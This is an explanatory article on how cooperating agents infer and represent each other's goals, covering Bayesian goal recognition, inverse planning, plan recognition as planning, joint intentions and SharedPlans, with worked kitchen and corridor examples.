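# How cooperating AI agents represent each other's goals, and what happens when they get them wrong

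## What it means to represent a partner's goal

When two agents share a task, each does better if it can anticipate the other. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, a language model with access to tools, or a person. The agent that tries to work out what another is doing is the observer, and the agent it watches is the partner. To anticipate the partner, the observer needs a model of it. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines such a model as a function that takes in part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its general style of play or its goal. An early example is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player in a game forecasts the other's moves from the frequencies of its past moves.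 By the 1980s, researchers were writing dialogue systems that tried to recognise a user's goals and plans.

Agents have much less need to represent each other's goals if they follow a shared protocol that settles who does what. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this breaks down when different parties build the agents. Nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation the agents will meet, or force agents with different owners to follow it.

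Agents that share a goal and can talk freely still need to represent what their partner means. Davidson and colleagues gave pairs of language models a small maze to solve together. Each model had a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two could say anything they liked but had to agree on every move. Of the 32 models tested, most did clearly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps. In one exchange, both agents were heading for the same exit, but one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

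Agents that train together can develop their own conventions, but these are useful only while the agents stay together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi with each other and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which a human partner would not immediately understand. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies cooperation without shared conventions. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists its assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the designer of one agent has no control over its teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively.

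### Overcooked

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, built by Carroll and colleagues, in which two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. The five original kitchens make coordination hard in different ways. For example, the cooks easily collide in one, and neither can finish a dish alone in another. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner one has never met.

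The original game has a single recipe, so the cooks never have to decide what to make. *NestRL* (2026) uses versions with three or six recipes, where they must choose. In *DuoCook* (2026), also based on the original game, the same model controls both cooks, so a good score is no evidence that the model could understand an independent partner.

### States, plans and goals

A state describes the situation at one moment. In the kitchen, it includes where each cook stands, what each is holding and what the pots contain. An action is a choice that can change the state. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) represents a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and an action as a list of facts that must hold beforehand together with the facts it adds and deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the goal holds. A policy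 is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state, including states that no sensible plan would pass through. A policy need not serve a goal. For example, a cook who always walks clockwise around the counter has a policy.

A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, together with its plan for achieving it. Masters and Vered (2021) point out in *What's the Context?* that identifying an agent's plan also identifies its goal. But different plans can lead to the same goal, so an observer can be right about the goal and wrong about the intention.

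Carroll and colleagues describe such a case in Overcooked. A human cook stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. The efficient plan is for the human to add an onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems about to pick up a dish and deliver it instead. An agent that expects its partner to act optimally will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser, so neither player adds the onion. Both players want soups delivered, and the agent is wrong only about how the human plans to do it. This error is a misattribution, which means ascribing to a partner a goal, intention or motive it does not have. It leads to a coordination failure, a joint outcome worse than the two could have reached by matching their actions.

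Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) defines it as inference from a set of hypotheses, here called the candidate set, given a model of the environment and a sequence of observations. In one of Pereira's examples, the partner rearranges lettered blocks, and the candidate goals are stacks that spell RED, BED and SAD. A partner who has just put E on top of D may be building either RED or BED, so the observer has to wait for more evidence. Pereira's definition, which follows the standard one, guarantees that the true goal is in the candidate set, but this isn't guaranteed with real partners.

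### Shared goals and mixed motives

In a shared-goal task, every outcome is worth the same to both agents. Zhang and colleagues model this as a game in which a single reward function scores states or actions, and both players receive that score. In a mixed-motive task, the agents' interests only partly overlap. Negotiation is the usual example. Both sides may gain from a deal, but Davidson and colleagues note that negotiators often have reason to withhold information and to deceive. The opposite extreme from a shared-goal task is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

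A wrong model of the other player does different damage in competitive and cooperative games. Carroll and colleagues compare two small examples. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the shared-goal game, the agent relies on the human to help reach the outcome worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available. The comparison depends on the agent's caution in the first game, since an agent that gambled on one particular blunder by its opponent would lose that protection. Comparable caution can keep a cooperating agent from reaching the best joint outcomes, which usually require it to rely on its partner.

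Agents can share a score without sharing every preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who disliked onions and fetched only tomatoes. The player's partner agent ignored this preference and added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. Agents in ad hoc teamwork can have such private goals as long as the goals never conflict, according to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). In a shared-goal task, an agent usually knows the final aim and has to infer its partner's current subtask or preferences. In a mixed-motive task, it must also infer how far its partner's interests align with its own.

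### From actions to goals

A few actions rarely single out one goal. Most observers therefore keep a probability for each goal in the candidate set and revise these probabilities as the partner acts. Bayes' rule governs the revision. In words, the probability of a goal after the observations is proportional to how probable those observations would be if the partner had that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. In symbols, with g for a goal, o for the observed actions, and h running through the whole candidate set:

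P(g | o) = P(o | g) · P(g) / Σₕ [P(o | h) · P(h)]

P(g) is the prior, P(o | g) is the likelihood, and P(g | o) is the posterior. The sum in the denominator makes the posteriors add up to one. Suppose a cook is making either tomato soup or a mixed soup, and the observer gives each a prior of 0.5. A cook making tomato soup would reach for a tomato with probability 0.9, and a cook making mixed soup would do so with probability 0.3. After the cook takes a tomato, the posterior for tomato soup is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. A second tomato, under the same likelihoods, raises it to 0.9.

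A goal outside the candidate set in effect has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no behaviour can raise that goal's probability, and all the probability is divided among the goals in the set. The priors on those goals cause less obvious problems. Masters and Vered found that authors often assume equal priors "without loss of generality" and leave it unclear whether the observer should update them after each observation or hold them fixed. The two procedures may give different answers.

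The likelihood is harder to supply. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, get it by modelling how an agent with a given goal would plan. They then reason backwards from the agent's actions to its goal, which they call inverse planning. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the effects of each action on the state, and costs or rewards. In their mazes, a step north, south, east or west costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2 until the agent reaches its goal. The value of an action is minus the total cost the agent can expect from taking it and continuing towards the goal.

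A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. Real ones hesitate and blunder, so Baker and colleagues assume a noisy-rational choice rule, which other authors call the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

The probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s is exp(β Q(s, a, g)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. Q(s, a, g) is the value of the action for that agent, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the agent chooses uniformly at random. If there are two actions and their values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so β means little without the units of Q.

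β determines how much an observer infers from a single step. Baker and colleagues explain that with a high β, the rule fits a shortest path very well and a wandering one very poorly, while with a low β it fits most paths moderately and none closely. An observer that assumes a high β will therefore reach firm conclusions early, and one careless step by its partner can mislead it badly. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) interprets β differently, as the observer's confidence in its own model of the person, and tracks β along with the person's destination because both may change. The exponential form also works for whole plans. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores how rational an observed sequence of actions is for each candidate goal and turns the scores into likelihoods.

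Masters and Vered report that some authors in this literature use "rational" to mean fully optimal, while others mean only sensitive to cost. They also report that the observer usually judges the partner by the observer's own estimate of the costs. A cook who takes a longer route because the floor is wet will look irrational to an observer that does not know about the floor.

### What the partner knows about the observer

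So far we have described keyhole recognition, in which the partner is unaware of the observer, or at least unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the partner knows about the observer and tries to make its goal clear. A partner may also try to hide its goal or suggest a false one, which Masters and Vered call deceptive recognition and Pereira calls obstructed recognition.

A partner does much the same calculation whether it wants to reveal its goal or hide it. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018), both kinds of partner choose actions based on what an observer with a given set of candidate goals would conclude from them. A helpful partner makes its plan legible by choosing actions specific to its true goal, while a secretive one chooses actions consistent with several goals so that the observer can't tell the true goal from the decoys.

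When Albrecht and Stone surveyed recognition methods, the great majority assumed a keyhole, meaning that the observed agent is unaware of the observer. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still makes this assumption and leaves aware partners to future work. Its example of a suitable case is a drone that monitors ground targets from high altitude. But two cooks in one kitchen can see each other, so one may pause or step aside because of the other. An observer that assumes a keyhole will take the pause as evidence about the cook's goal. A secretive partner may also deceive the observer more than once. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that classical methods typically treat each episode separately and do not adapt to repeated deception.

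### The corridor

In a corridor with two destinations, the observer's problem is small enough to work out by hand. The partner stands in the middle, five cells from a chopping board at one end and five cells from a plate rack at the other. The candidate set contains two goals, reaching the board and reaching the rack, which the observer considers equally probable before the partner moves. The partner moves one cell at a time and incurs a penalty of 1 for each step.

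The observer works nearby and can prepare for the next step, with vegetables if the partner is going to chop or soup if the partner is fetching a plate. It scores 10 if its preparation matches the partner's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting scores 7 whatever the partner's goal is. After each of the partner's steps, the observer has to decide whether it has seen enough to choose what to prepare.

How an agent represents its partner's goal depends on how it describes the partner, and researchers have defended four kinds of description. The logical tradition treats a goal as a condition the partner wants to make true, and an intention as a commitment to achieving it. A second tradition, which includes inverse planning, represents the goal as a reward function over states and assumes the partner seeks a high total reward. A third uses a task hierarchy, in which the goal is a task that breaks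 down into subtasks and finally into single actions. Other researchers use no formal goal and aim only to predict the partner's actions well.

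## Goals as logical conditions and commitments

In the logical tradition, a goal is a formula that is true or false in a given state, such as "the soup is on the counter". Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, write goals and actions in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A STRIPS goal is a set of facts that must all hold at the end of the plan. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. For example, to serve soup, a cook must be holding an empty dish beside a pot of cooked soup, and serving it leaves the dish full and the pot empty.

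This approach is attractive mainly because one description of a goal serves several purposes. An agent can give the description to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, and then carry out the resulting plan. An observer can use the same description and planner to find out which goals would make sense of a partner's actions. The planner's output also explains the inference, because it is a complete plan that includes every observed action. Most earlier recognisers needed a plan library, a stock of known ways to achieve each goal. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows that such libraries can be translated into STRIPS.

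### Plan recognition as planning

The 2009 method assumes that the partner is perfectly rational and so always follows an optimal plan. It keeps a candidate goal only if some optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the same order. The plan may contain other actions in between, so the observer doesn't need to see everything the partner does.

To run this test with planning software, Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into extra goals. Each observed action gets a marker, a fact that becomes true only when the partner performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then finds the lowest cost of reaching the original goal alone, and the lowest cost of reaching it and making all the markers true. If the two costs are equal, the partner could have taken all the observed actions as part of a lowest-cost plan for that goal.

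In one example, six lettered blocks stand in a single stack, and the partner may be building YEAR, YEAST or TRAY. The observer sees the partner lift T off A, lift R off E, and pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 actions. Only TRAY has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed moves, so the observer rules out the other two words.

This test is too strict for a partner who makes mistakes. Suppose someone crosses a grid towards one of six destinations and takes a slightly roundabout route. If the route isn't part of a shortest path to any of them, the test rules out all six, including the right one. The test also can't rank the goals it doesn't rule out.

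In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal g, the planner now finds the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observations, c(g, o), and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not, c(g, ¬o). The difference between them determines the likelihood:

P(o | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · [c(g, o) − c(g, ¬o)]))

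If the two costs are equal, the likelihood is 0.5. It is lower if the observed actions are a detour on the way to g, and higher if avoiding them would require a detour. β is again the rationality parameter, but it multiplies the costs of whole plans, whereas Baker and colleagues apply it to the values of single actions. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors to give the posteriors.

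Suppose the partner in the corridor has taken one step towards the chopping board, and let β = 1. Every plan for reaching the board contains that step, because there is no other route. The shortest plan without it therefore counts as infinitely long, and the likelihood for the board is exactly 1. A partner who wants the plate rack would have to step back and then walk five more cells, making 7 steps including the first, while walking straight to the rack takes 5. The likelihood for the rack is therefore 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.119.

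| Goal | Cheapest plan with the step | Cheapest plan without it | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | 5 | none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Rack | 7 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

If the observer now prepares vegetables, it can expect about 8.9 points, compared with 7 for waiting. One step is therefore enough for it to act, and this holds for any β above about 0.14.

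For each goal, Ramírez and Geffner compare the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that avoids them, rather than measuring how much the observations add to the cost of the best plan overall. They explain the choice with an agent that can move only vertically or horizontally. Three goals lie above it, and only the middle one is directly overhead. The agent moves up. This step lies on a shortest path to each goal, so measuring the added cost would not distinguish between them. But only the middle goal requires the step for a shortest path, so the comparison with plans that avoid it gives that goal the highest posterior.

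The formula is also an approximation because it compares only an optimal plan that contains the observed action with an optimal plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four optimal plans, only one of which contains the observed action. The formula sets the likelihood of the action at 0.5, although an agent that chose evenly among the four plans would perform it a quarter of the time.

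The tests covered six domains. In one, the observer had to identify which of 20 candidate words a partner was spelling with blocks. When the observer saw half of the partner's actions and used an optimal planner, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, with about two words tied for first place on average. With a much faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word came top in only 54% of problems, because the faster planner overestimates some costs and the observer uses those costs to infer the goal. In all these tests, the observed actions came from plans made with the observer's own action model, so the results don't show how well the method works when that model is wrong.

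### Goals about sequences of events

A STRIPS goal describes only the final state, but people often care about what happens on the way. A cook may want to wash the board after cutting raw chicken and before cutting salad. The kitchen can look the same at the end whether or not the cook washed it in between.

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, can express such goals. It adds operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a formula can require that nobody cuts salad until the board is clean. Each formula is either true or false of a whole finite sequence of states, so it still can't represent degrees of success.

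*Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) describes a recogniser for these goals and for goals in a related logic whose operators refer to the past. The recogniser allows an action to have several possible outcomes, whereas Ramírez and Geffner assumed that each action has one. It was accurate across six planning domains. An earlier version, described in *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo, 2021), was accurate even when the observer saw only some of the partner's actions.

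### Intention as commitment

A goal formula specifies what would satisfy a partner, but not how long the partner will keep trying or what would make it stop. Theories of intention try to fill this gap, and most of those in AI build on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise Bratman's view of intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. On this view, an intention gives the agent the problem of how to do what it intends, rules out conflicting options, and leads the agent to check whether it has succeeded and, if not, to try again.

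Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out to capture these roles in logic by specifying when an agent may give up a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In a slightly revised version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) use in *On Acting Together*, an agent has a persistent goal p if:

- it believes that p is currently false;
- it wants p to become true at some point;
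- it will continue to want this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that its reason for wanting p no longer applies.

An agent intends to perform an action when it has a persistent goal of having performed that action while believing throughout that it was doing so. So a cook who accidentally knocks an onion into the pot has not carried out an intention to add one.

This lets the observer predict more than a goal alone would. If a cook who intends to serve soup finds the dish dispenser empty, the observer can expect the cook to look for a dish elsewhere. It can also expect the cook to stop if someone else serves the soup or the last pot breaks.

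Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, while Rao and Georgeff treat it as a separate attitude that can't be reduced to the other two. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent by three sets of possible futures: those it believes are open to it, those it wants, and those it has committed itself to. The agent must believe that its goals are achievable, and it can intend only what is among its goals.

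Their scheme also separates what an agent intends from what it expects. In their example, someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts can intend to have one filled without intending to be in pain. An observer can go wrong by treating every foreseeable effect of an action as its purpose. For example, a cook may know that fetching a plate will briefly block the aisle, but have no wish to block it.

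### Joint intentions and the duty to inform

Levesque and colleagues asked what changes when two agents commit to something together. Suppose A is leading B home in a two-car convoy until B recognises the way. Each intends to do its part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may wrongly conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Either mistake breaks up the convoy, although neither driver has abandoned the other. Even if both drivers read each other correctly, B may be afraid to pull over in case A misunderstands.

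Levesque and colleagues show that it is not enough to treat the pair as a single agent with a persistent goal and replace belief in the definition with mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, each believes that the other does, and so on without end. The resulting definition fails when one agent privately discovers that the goal is impossible. That agent has to drop the goal, but the definition requires both to keep it until they mutually believe that it is impossible.

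They solve the problem with the concept of a weak goal. An agent has a weak goal p if it still wants to achieve p, or has found out that p is true or impossible and wants both agents to know. Two agents are jointly committed to p if they mutually believe that p is currently false, that they both want it, and that each will keep p at least as a weak goal. The commitment ends only when they mutually believe that p is true, impossible or no longer relevant.

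Each agent is therefore individually committed to p, so it can't drop the goal merely because it suspects that the other has done so. An agent that privately learns that p is true or impossible also becomes committed to making this mutually believed, usually by telling its partner. In the convoy, B must signal when it knows the way. Until B signals, A can assume that B is still following and doesn't have to guess from the movements of B's car.

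Levesque and colleagues argue that it is rational to keep working even when one suspects that a partner has given up, because the partner is committed to saying so if the work is pointless. If agents stopped at the first suspicion, few joint projects would survive. This argument depends on trust. If either agent doubts the other's commitment, or believes that the other doubts its own, there is no joint commitment. The theory doesn't explain how to establish that trust, and Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help an agent detect deception or recognise genuine commitment. They also assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is hard to guarantee when messages may get lost.

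Simulated military exercises in the mid-1990s tested the theory with teams of helicopter pilot agents. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes failures that occurred when each agent followed coordination rules written for specific situations. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. A commander once flew home after a battle without its company.

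Tambe replaced many of the special rules with STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on joint intentions. Before starting a team action, the agents request and confirm each other's commitment. An agent that privately concludes that the action has been achieved, is impossible or is irrelevant must tell the others. (The weak goal of Levesque and colleagues doesn't cover irrelevance.) Tambe lists nine breakdowns of the kind described above and reports that STEAM addressed all of them, though it couldn't always save the mission. For example, when the scout crashed, the company recognised that it could no longer scout the area and returned to base.

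Teams that always communicated sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as teams that weighed the overhead of each message against the risk of miscoordination. With more than six agents in the attack exercise, the simulation of the teams that always communicated could no longer keep up with real time. Teams that sent almost no messages failed in several of the scenarios. Agents with a duty to inform each other also still had to watch each other. When Tambe moved STEAM to simulated football, only 38% of its general rules carried over at first, partly because the players couldn't recognise when a teammate had failed to complete a pass.

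### SharedPlans

A joint commitment to making dinner leaves open who will cook what. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with SharedPlans, a theory of what group members must believe and intend to carry out a complex action together. The members must mutually believe in a recipe, the set of steps that makes up the action, though they may still be working out parts of it. Each must intend that the group perform the action and that the others succeed in their steps. Each step also needs its own plan, which may belong to one member or several.

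In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she needs to avoid taking a pan he is using. For the dessert, both must know the details. An agent therefore has to represent more of its partner's plan for some parts of a task than for others. Kate's intention that Dan succeed also gives her a reason to help him, which her intention to make the appetiser would not.

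According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, researchers in this tradition agree that a group's plan is more than the sum of its members' plans but disagree about what has to be added. Bratman holds that ordinary intentions are enough if they refer to each other in the right way and are accompanied by beliefs and mutual beliefs. Grosz and Kraus also avoid treating joint intention as basic, but they add the attitude of intending that someone else succeed.

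Tambe compares how the two theories explain communication. Under joint intentions, scouts who finish their work must announce it because the team's action has ended. Under SharedPlans, they announce it because they intend the team to take the next step, which it can't do until it knows the scouting is over. SharedPlans requires more reasoning, but it also explains why the scouts should report the enemy's coordinates, which the attackers need to choose their positions. Under joint intentions, the scouts could meet their commitment by announcing only that the scouting is over, without giving the coordinates. STEAM starts from joint intentions and lets designers specify which information a later step requires.

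### Agents that recognise goals while they work

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program built around Bratman's distinctions. It stores its beliefs, goals and plans, and tracks its progress on each intention. It may have several intentions at once and must decide which to advance next. Until recently, BDI agents that considered other agents when scheduling their intentions had to be told those agents' goals.

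*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, IJCAI 2023) removed this requirement. Its agent infers its partner's goals from the partner's recent actions, simulates what the partner will probably do next, and schedules its own intentions around that. To infer the goals, it uses a neural network rather than logic. The network is trained to estimate how useful each action is for each candidate goal, and the agent compares the partner's actions with those the network rates most useful. It keeps all the goals that fit nearly as well as the best one, because the partner may be pursuing several.

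Dann and colleagues tested the agent in Craft World, a grid where two agents gather scarce materials and make items worth one point each. They used ten scenarios, some cooperative, some competitive and some in which each agent tried to maximize only its own score. They paired the agent with four kinds of partner in each scenario and averaged the results over 500 random layouts. In all 40 combinations of scenario and partner, the agent outscored a scheduler that ignored the partner, by 0.79 points on average. It scored 0.20 points less than a scheduler that was given the partner's goals. The agent's average scores ranged from 0.5 to 4.7.

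In several combinations, Dann and colleagues' agent even beat the scheduler that knew the partner's goals. They attribute this to how each scheduler predicted the partner's behaviour. The informed scheduler assumed that the partner would pursue all its goals together efficiently. Their agent assumed that the partner would pursue one at a time, which was closer to what some partners did.

### Wrong models and missing goals

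A common objection to the logical approach is that it requires the observer to have a correct action model and a complete set of candidate goals. Suppose the plate rack in the corridor is locked, and the key hangs one cell from the middle, on the side of the board. A partner who wants a plate must now first step towards the board, so that step has a likelihood of 1 for both goals and the posteriors remain at 0.5. An observer whose model omits the lock still calculates a probability of 0.89 for the board and prepares vegetables. It will be right half the time and score 5 on average, whereas waiting would have scored 7.

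Pereira addresses this problem by letting actions have possible preconditions and effects as well as known ones, so the model can represent what the observer is unsure of. In the corridor, "holding the key" would be a possible precondition for reaching the rack. If the observer thinks the rack is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the likelihood of the step for a partner who wants a plate is the average of 1 and 0.119, or 0.56. The posterior for the board is then 0.64. Preparing vegetables is worth only an expected 6.4 points, so the observer waits for more evidence.

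Pereira's recognisers rely on landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. They don't average over complete models, because the number of possible models doubles with every uncertain entry. One recogniser scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks the partner has reached, and another gives more weight to landmarks that few other goals share. Neither has to run a planner during recognition. Pereira tested them on standard problems after removing information from the action models and marking it as only possible. At most levels of incompleteness, they were fast and accurate compared with the original landmark methods, which ignore the uncertain entries. For continuous settings such as navigation, Pereira trained neural networks to learn the effects of actions from past observations, then applied the cost-difference method to the learned model.

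This work greatly reduces the need for a perfect action model, but it still assumes that the candidate set includes the true goal. Suppose the partner in the corridor is going to a sink two cells from the middle, on the board's side, and the observer has never considered the sink. After two steps, the partner reaches the sink and stops, but the formula gives the board a posterior of 0.98.

Dann and colleagues measured how such a gap affected the observer's score. In one scenario the partner wanted to make sticks, but the observer's candidates were only cloth and planks. Averaged over the four kinds of partner, the observer scored 3.3 points, against 4.5 for the scheduler that knew the goal and 2.6 for the one that ignored the partner. Dann and colleagues suggest that the observer still did better than the scheduler that ignored the partner because planks and sticks both require wood. The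 observer was wrong about what its partner was making, but it could foresee that they would compete for the same trees.

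## Goals as rewards over states

The state-based tradition represents a goal as a reward function, so it can describe a cook who prefers tomato soup, settles for onion soup if the tomatoes are far away, and sometimes walks to the wrong shelf. A logical goal, which either holds or doesn't, is a special case. If the goal is "the soup is on the counter", every step has a negative reward until the agent reaches a state where that condition holds.

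### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which may be negative to represent costs;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

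"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the past matters, the state has to include it. For example, the state of a kitchen could include whether anyone has washed the cutting board since using it for chicken. Even so, Markov rewards can't express some tasks.

To plan in an MDP, an agent needs the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus whatever the agent can expect afterwards:

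Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the best action in state s′. The equation defines values in terms of other values, so a planner typically starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

Baker and colleagues sketch how a restaurant kitchen would fit this scheme. The state includes the staff, the ingredients and the free burners, and the head chef's actions include delegating tasks. Sending a line cook for two eggs is a step toward both a frittata and a soufflé, so an observer who sees only this can't tell which dish the chef has in mind.

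Rewards can also represent trade-offs. Suppose the partner in the corridor gets 10 for reaching the chopping board and 8 for reaching the plate rack, and stops at whichever it reaches first. Each step still subtracts 1. From the middle, five steps from each, its total reward would be 10 − 5 = 5 at the board and 8 − 5 = 3 at the rack, so it goes to the board. If it starts one step from the rack and nine from the board, the totals are 7 for the rack and 1 for the board, so it goes to the rack. The same reward function predicts both choices, while the goal "be at the board" predicts only the first.

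### Inverse planning step by step

Inverse planning starts with ordinary planning. For each candidate goal g, the observer works out the values Q(s, a, g) that the partner's actions would have if g were its goal. The noisy-rational rule then converts these values into a probability, P(a | s, g), for each action. Next, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions it has seen:

P(a₁, …, aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

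Multiplying the probabilities of the choices is valid because, in this model, each choice depends only on the current state and the goal. Bayes' rule then uses the product as the likelihood to give the posterior probability of each goal.

Suppose the partner in the corridor wants only to reach one end, with β = 1 and equal priors. It needs five steps if its first step is toward that end and seven if its first step is away from it.

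| Partner's goal | Value of a step towards the board | Value of a step towards the rack | Probability of stepping towards the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | −5 | −7 | 0.881 |
| Rack | −7 | −5 | 0.119 |

A partner who wants the board is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to step towards it as one who does not. Each step towards the board multiplies the odds on it by e². The odds began at 1, so the posterior after one step is e² / (1 + e²) = 0.881. A second step raises the odds to e⁴, or about 55, and the posterior to 0.982. After the first step, preparing vegetables is already worth an expected 8.8 points, against 7 for waiting. The observer should act after one step for any β above about 0.42.

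The method of Ramírez and Geffner, which compares whole plans, gave 0.89 after one step. It differs from inverse planning in how it treats a partner who wants the board but sets off the wrong way. Such a partner turns round and eventually steps from the middle towards the board, so the whole-plan method still gives that step a likelihood of 1. Inverse planning uses the probability that the partner would take the step at that moment. A noisy partner who wants the board would set off the wrong way 12% of the time, so the likelihood is only 0.881. After one step, the odds are e² under inverse planning and 1 + e² under the whole-plan method. After two steps, both methods give about 0.982.

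The observer can also use the posterior to predict the partner's next action. To do this, it averages the action's probability under each goal, weighted by the posterior probability of that goal. After one step towards the board, the probability of another is 0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119, or 0.79.

### Goals that change and goals with detours

So far the partner has had one fixed goal. Baker and colleagues also tried two richer assumptions, one that the agent may switch goals and the other that it may have a subgoal to visit before its final one. They compared these with a simple heuristic based only on the agent's latest move. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked destinations and judged where it was heading. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people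 saw how an agent reached its goal from one or more starting points and predicted its route from a new one. The table shows how closely each model's output correlated with people's judgements.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| New route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

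The heuristic did well in the first experiment because the latest move usually points to the goal. It failed when earlier moves mattered. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to goal B. People then rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest move was consistent with both. Inverse planning accounts for these ratings because an agent that wanted B would have used the gap.

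These correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. No single assumption about goals gave the best agreement in all three tasks. An observer that assumes goals are fixed must treat every detour as a mistake, and the fixed-goal model's best fit to the first two experiments had a β of only 0.5.

### Partners who teach

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with using it to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would want coffee too. Second, the method assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if the robot were not there, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to go slowly, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee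 is.

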